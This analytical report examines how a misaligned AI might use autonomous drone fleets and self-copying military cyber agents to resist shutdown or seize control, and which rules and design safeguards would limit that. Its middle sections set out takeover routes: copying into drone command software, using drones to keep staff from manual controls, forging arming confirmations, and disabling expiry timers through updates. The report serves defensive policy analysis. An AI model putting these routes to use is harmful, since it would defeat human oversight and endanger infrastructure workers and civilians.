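Not every drone that gets through hits its target. In the May raid, Ukraine failed to stop 66 drones and recorded at least 50 strikes, or about three strikes for every four of those drones. At that rate, the 600 arrivals would produce about 450 hits. That wouldn't change either verdict, but an assessor should subtract the expected misses when the result is close.

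### Weapons run out, but software can copy itself

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that ethicists who study military AI have focused too much on physical weapons and too little on the risk of losing control. A platform that escapes human control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so they compare a single rogue platform to an industrial accident. They are more worried about cyber agents, AI systems that plan and carry out attacks on computer networks by themselves.

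The main difference, in their view, is that a cyber agent can copy itself. They accept that one model running in one data centre is as fragile as one weapon. But once it has spread copies across many networks, defenders have to find every one, because any that survive can spread again. A cyber agent could also attack without losing any copies, whereas a drone fleet shrinks with each attack until people replace the losses.

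Software can do a lot of damage without drones. Dubber and Lazar cite WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread around the world in 2017 and together caused more than $14 billion of damage. That is twice the SBU's own estimate of the damage from Operation Spiderweb, even though neither program could adapt its behaviour. But neither gave anyone control of a government, so the distinction between disruption and control applies to cyberattacks too.

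Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that, when they wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous cyber agent. AI tools could already help with every stage of an attack, but they were weakest at the final stage, in which the agent decides for itself how to achieve its goal. Dubber and Lazar also acknowledge that running one large model in pieces across distant computers would be slow. They regard these limits as engineering problems that well-resourced states could probably solve within a few years.

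The contrast between software that can copy itself and weapons that depend on supplies is probably too sharp. Software also depends on supplies, because its copies need computers and electricity, which people can switch off. The comparison with an industrial accident assumes a single rogue platform, and 3,000 drones under one command would be far worse. The contrast still holds for fleets in one important respect, because command software can't make a drone copy itself.

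An AI seeking a takeover would therefore gain more from controlling the software that commands the drones than from the drones themselves. If copies of the AI spread to several command systems, it could reach more of the fleet, and any copies that survived the first attack could use the next drones that people prepared. Shooting down the drones would not remove these copies, but they would still depend on people for new drones.

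Drones could physically keep people away from equipment, which software alone cannot do. Dubber and Lazar recommend that power and water companies keep the ability to run their systems by hand if a cyberattack disables the controls. Manual operation works only if staff can reach the equipment. An AI that had already disabled the controls could use a few hundred drones to keep staff away, and might need to do so for only a day or two.

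## Rules and design choices that keep the limits in place, and signs that they are failing

An AI using a few hundred drones to keep staff away from a power station would depend on which drones engineers and commanders had left ready to launch. Short endurance, small magazines and the need for human launch crews are partly the result of choices those people make. Physics limits how long a quadcopter of a given weight can hover on a given battery, but an engineer can replace rotors with wings, carry less explosive and a larger battery, or add a rack for more munitions. A commander can order crews to fit warheads weeks before they are needed.

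Some of these choices can be reversed much faster than others. A new airframe or a loading robot takes months or years, an order to keep drones armed takes effect within a day, and a software setting can change in minutes. Human control may already be a software setting on some weapons. In a 2023 post on a Red Cross blog, the academics Bode and Watts write that the maker of the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". After a UN panel suggested that Kargu-2s had attacked people autonomously in Libya, the maker said that an operator fully performs every mission. If the autonomous mode exists, an army that already has Kargu-2s could start using it without buying anything new.

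### Rules on duration, area and scale

Rules matter because they affect the kind of fleet a misaligned AI would find. No rule would restrain the AI directly, since it would have no reason to obey.

The case that autonomous weapons would give an AI little leverage depends on limits on their use, and the recommendations of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, come closest to providing them. Since 2021 the ICRC has urged states to limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, over what area and on what scale, so that people can still exercise judgement over a specific attack. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC also wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. These recommendations are not binding, and the ICRC has not specified a number of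 hours, kilometres or weapons. A limit on scale could restrain a fleet during one attack, but an army could comply in every attack and still own a million drones that take orders from one headquarters.

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that existing humanitarian law requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. These duties apply to attacks by fleets as well as by single weapons, but they don't limit how many drones a state may keep armed.

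Directive 3000.09 is binding within the US Department of Defense. Its last published text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The directive sets no maximum, so a drone can wait for three weeks and still comply if its commander intended that.

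The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, missions or targets requires a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, which probably excludes most drones with terminal autonomy from review, because a person still chooses their targets. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or mines, so it might not cover a robot that reloads drones or a drone that perches for weeks like a mine.

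Each review covers one weapon system, so it can miss the risk from a program that commands many approved weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system would require a new definition of autonomous weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that software that advises commanders can escape strict definitions because it shapes lethal decisions without carrying them out. The paper proposes extra oversight for any system that contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if only through advice, and depends on machine learning that poses its own risks, such as unpredictable escalation. This test would cover much command software, which is where a misaligned AI is most likely to be.

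On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new text seems to have become public by early December. The memorandum calls for faster deployment and for AI systems that people can monitor and correct. It also orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This guards against tampering, but a developer that discovered its own model was misaligned would need the government's permission to switch it off in military systems.

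A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the directive ensures autonomous weapons have geographic limits and people can terminate their use (Gallego, 2026). He was worried about a rushed revision, partly because foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into attacking friendly troops or civilians. A hostile AI could exploit the same weaknesses.

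A law would be harder to reverse than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would write the existing reviews into law and require ways for operators to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang was uncertain whether the Senate text would get through Congress. The Senate text relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

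International talks have produced less. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, and the convention's decisions require consensus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible.

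For now, the conference's result does not oblige any state to limit an autonomous weapon or a fleet of them. But the convention's amended mine protocol sets a precedent for limiting how long a weapon works. At least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that a force scatters from a distance must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. A battery that runs flat can serve as the back-up for mines that fail to destroy themselves, so short endurance is already a safety feature in treaty law.

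### Design choices that keep people necessary

An expiry timer would apply the same idea to drones by disarming any that had waited too long, which would limit how many an AI could accumulate before an attack. If deceived crews put out 50 drones a day and each can wait for two weeks, 700 will be in place by the end of the second week. With a 24-hour timer, no more than about 50 would be armed at any time. The military drawback is large, because a force that legitimately wanted 50 drones waiting throughout those two weeks would have to put out 700 instead of 50. An enemy who knew the time limit could also wait it out.

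An AI that controlled the command software could disable a timer in the drone's ordinary software with the next update, so the timer would have to run on a separate circuit that no message could reset. Even then, the timer would not stop an attack made before it ran out.

Storing warheads apart from drones slows down that kind of attack. If fitting a warhead took ten minutes, arming 3,000 drones would take 500 hours of work, or ten hours for 50 trained people. A force under surprise attack would face the same delay, and an enemy could leave all its drones unarmed by destroying the warhead store.

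This separation would still hold if the command software were compromised, because the software can't move warheads itself. It could still send a convincing order to the store's staff, so they need to confirm unusual orders with someone they know, through a channel the command software does not control.

Arming by hand requires a person at the launcher to complete a physical step before each drone can explode. If one soldier needed 30 seconds to arm each drone, launching the 48 drones on China's Atlas vehicle would take 24 minutes instead of the claimed two and a half. The soldier would also have to stand beside live munitions, perhaps within reach of enemy drones, and the force could no longer leave sealed containers ready to fire.

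The crew's arming step still works after a software compromise if it is physical. A confirmation button on a tablet would give no protection, because compromised software could forge its signal. A crew that arms drones and leaves them in waiting mode also gives up its chance to refuse later.

Separate command systems limit how far a compromise can spread. In the earlier example, 60% of a fleet of 10,000 drones were ready to launch, defences stopped 80% of those launched, and an AI needed 300 drones to get through to hold off a shutdown. If the fleet were split into ten units of 1,000 drones, each with its own command system, an AI that took over one system and launched all its ready drones would get 120 through, so it would need three systems. If it had an independent 5% chance of taking over each system, its chance of getting at least three would be about 1%, compared with a 5% chance of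 taking over a single shared system.

That advantage disappears if all ten units run the same software with the same flaw, or can be accessed through the same maintenance account. Separation also makes it harder for units to share what they see and pass targets to one another, which is why the US Army wants to get rid of it. Some separation may remain for other reasons. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's effort to speed up its use of drones, will let each regional commander choose a different mix of systems. But a mixed fleet may still lack separation, because one program can give orders to different kinds of drones.

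Physical barriers protect better against compromised software, while separate systems reduce how many crews a single false order can reach. If a force used both, an AI would have to deceive several groups of people through several systems. The force would also fight more slowly, so commanders would be under most pressure to drop these measures in a war or crisis.

### Signs that the argument no longer holds

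The table gives suggested thresholds, which an assessor can adjust to the size of the force and what an AI would need from it.

| Sign | What would count | Where to find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended launch and reloading | A launcher fires, reloads and fires again with nobody present | Contract requirements for robotic loading, footage of exercises, unit staffing tables |
| Waiting times of weeks | Armed drones can wait for more than a week and still attack | Makers' standby figures, test reports, warnings to mine-clearance teams, drones found at the front |
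| One system able to task most of the fleet | More than half of the ready drones accept missions from one program | Contracts for common controllers, lists of compatible drones, large exercises |
| Warheads fitted in storage | Drones sit armed in containers during peacetime | Explosives-safety rules, photographs of depots, accident reports |
| Software starts attacks | People monitor attacks but no longer approve them | Targeting doctrine, waivers of weapons policy, accounts from operators |
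| Weaker independent testing | Testers lose staff or money while deliveries grow | Defence budgets, auditors' reports, parliamentary hearings |

Launching without a crew matters much less if people still have to reload, because an AI could then fire only one salvo without their help. Some signs are worse in combination. If crews leave armed drones waiting for weeks and one system can assign missions to them all, the need for people to launch and resupply them offers little protection against a first attack.

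The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is worth watching for signs of common control in the United States. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon intends to choose the command's first permanent commander by 7 January 2027. The command's software contracts could give one program control of the drones, though a headquarters alone does not.

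NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine that anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The revision therefore suggests that the military may be moving towards letting software start attacks, but it does not show that the military already does so.

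The Pentagon approved that revision without announcing it, and the public can see nothing newer than the 2018 edition. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials also repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed. However, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive and give its reasons, the weapon concerned and the waiver's expected duration. Those notices may not be public, so an assessor outside government might have to ask committee staff or rely on what members say in hearings.

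Other militaries may reveal even less, leaving only wreckage, satellite images, state media and makers' brochures as evidence. Bode and Watts warn that much of what the public knows about loitering munitions comes from sources close to their manufacturers. Dated copies of brochures are therefore useful. The Kargu-2's earlier advertising, for example, gives reason to doubt its maker's later account.
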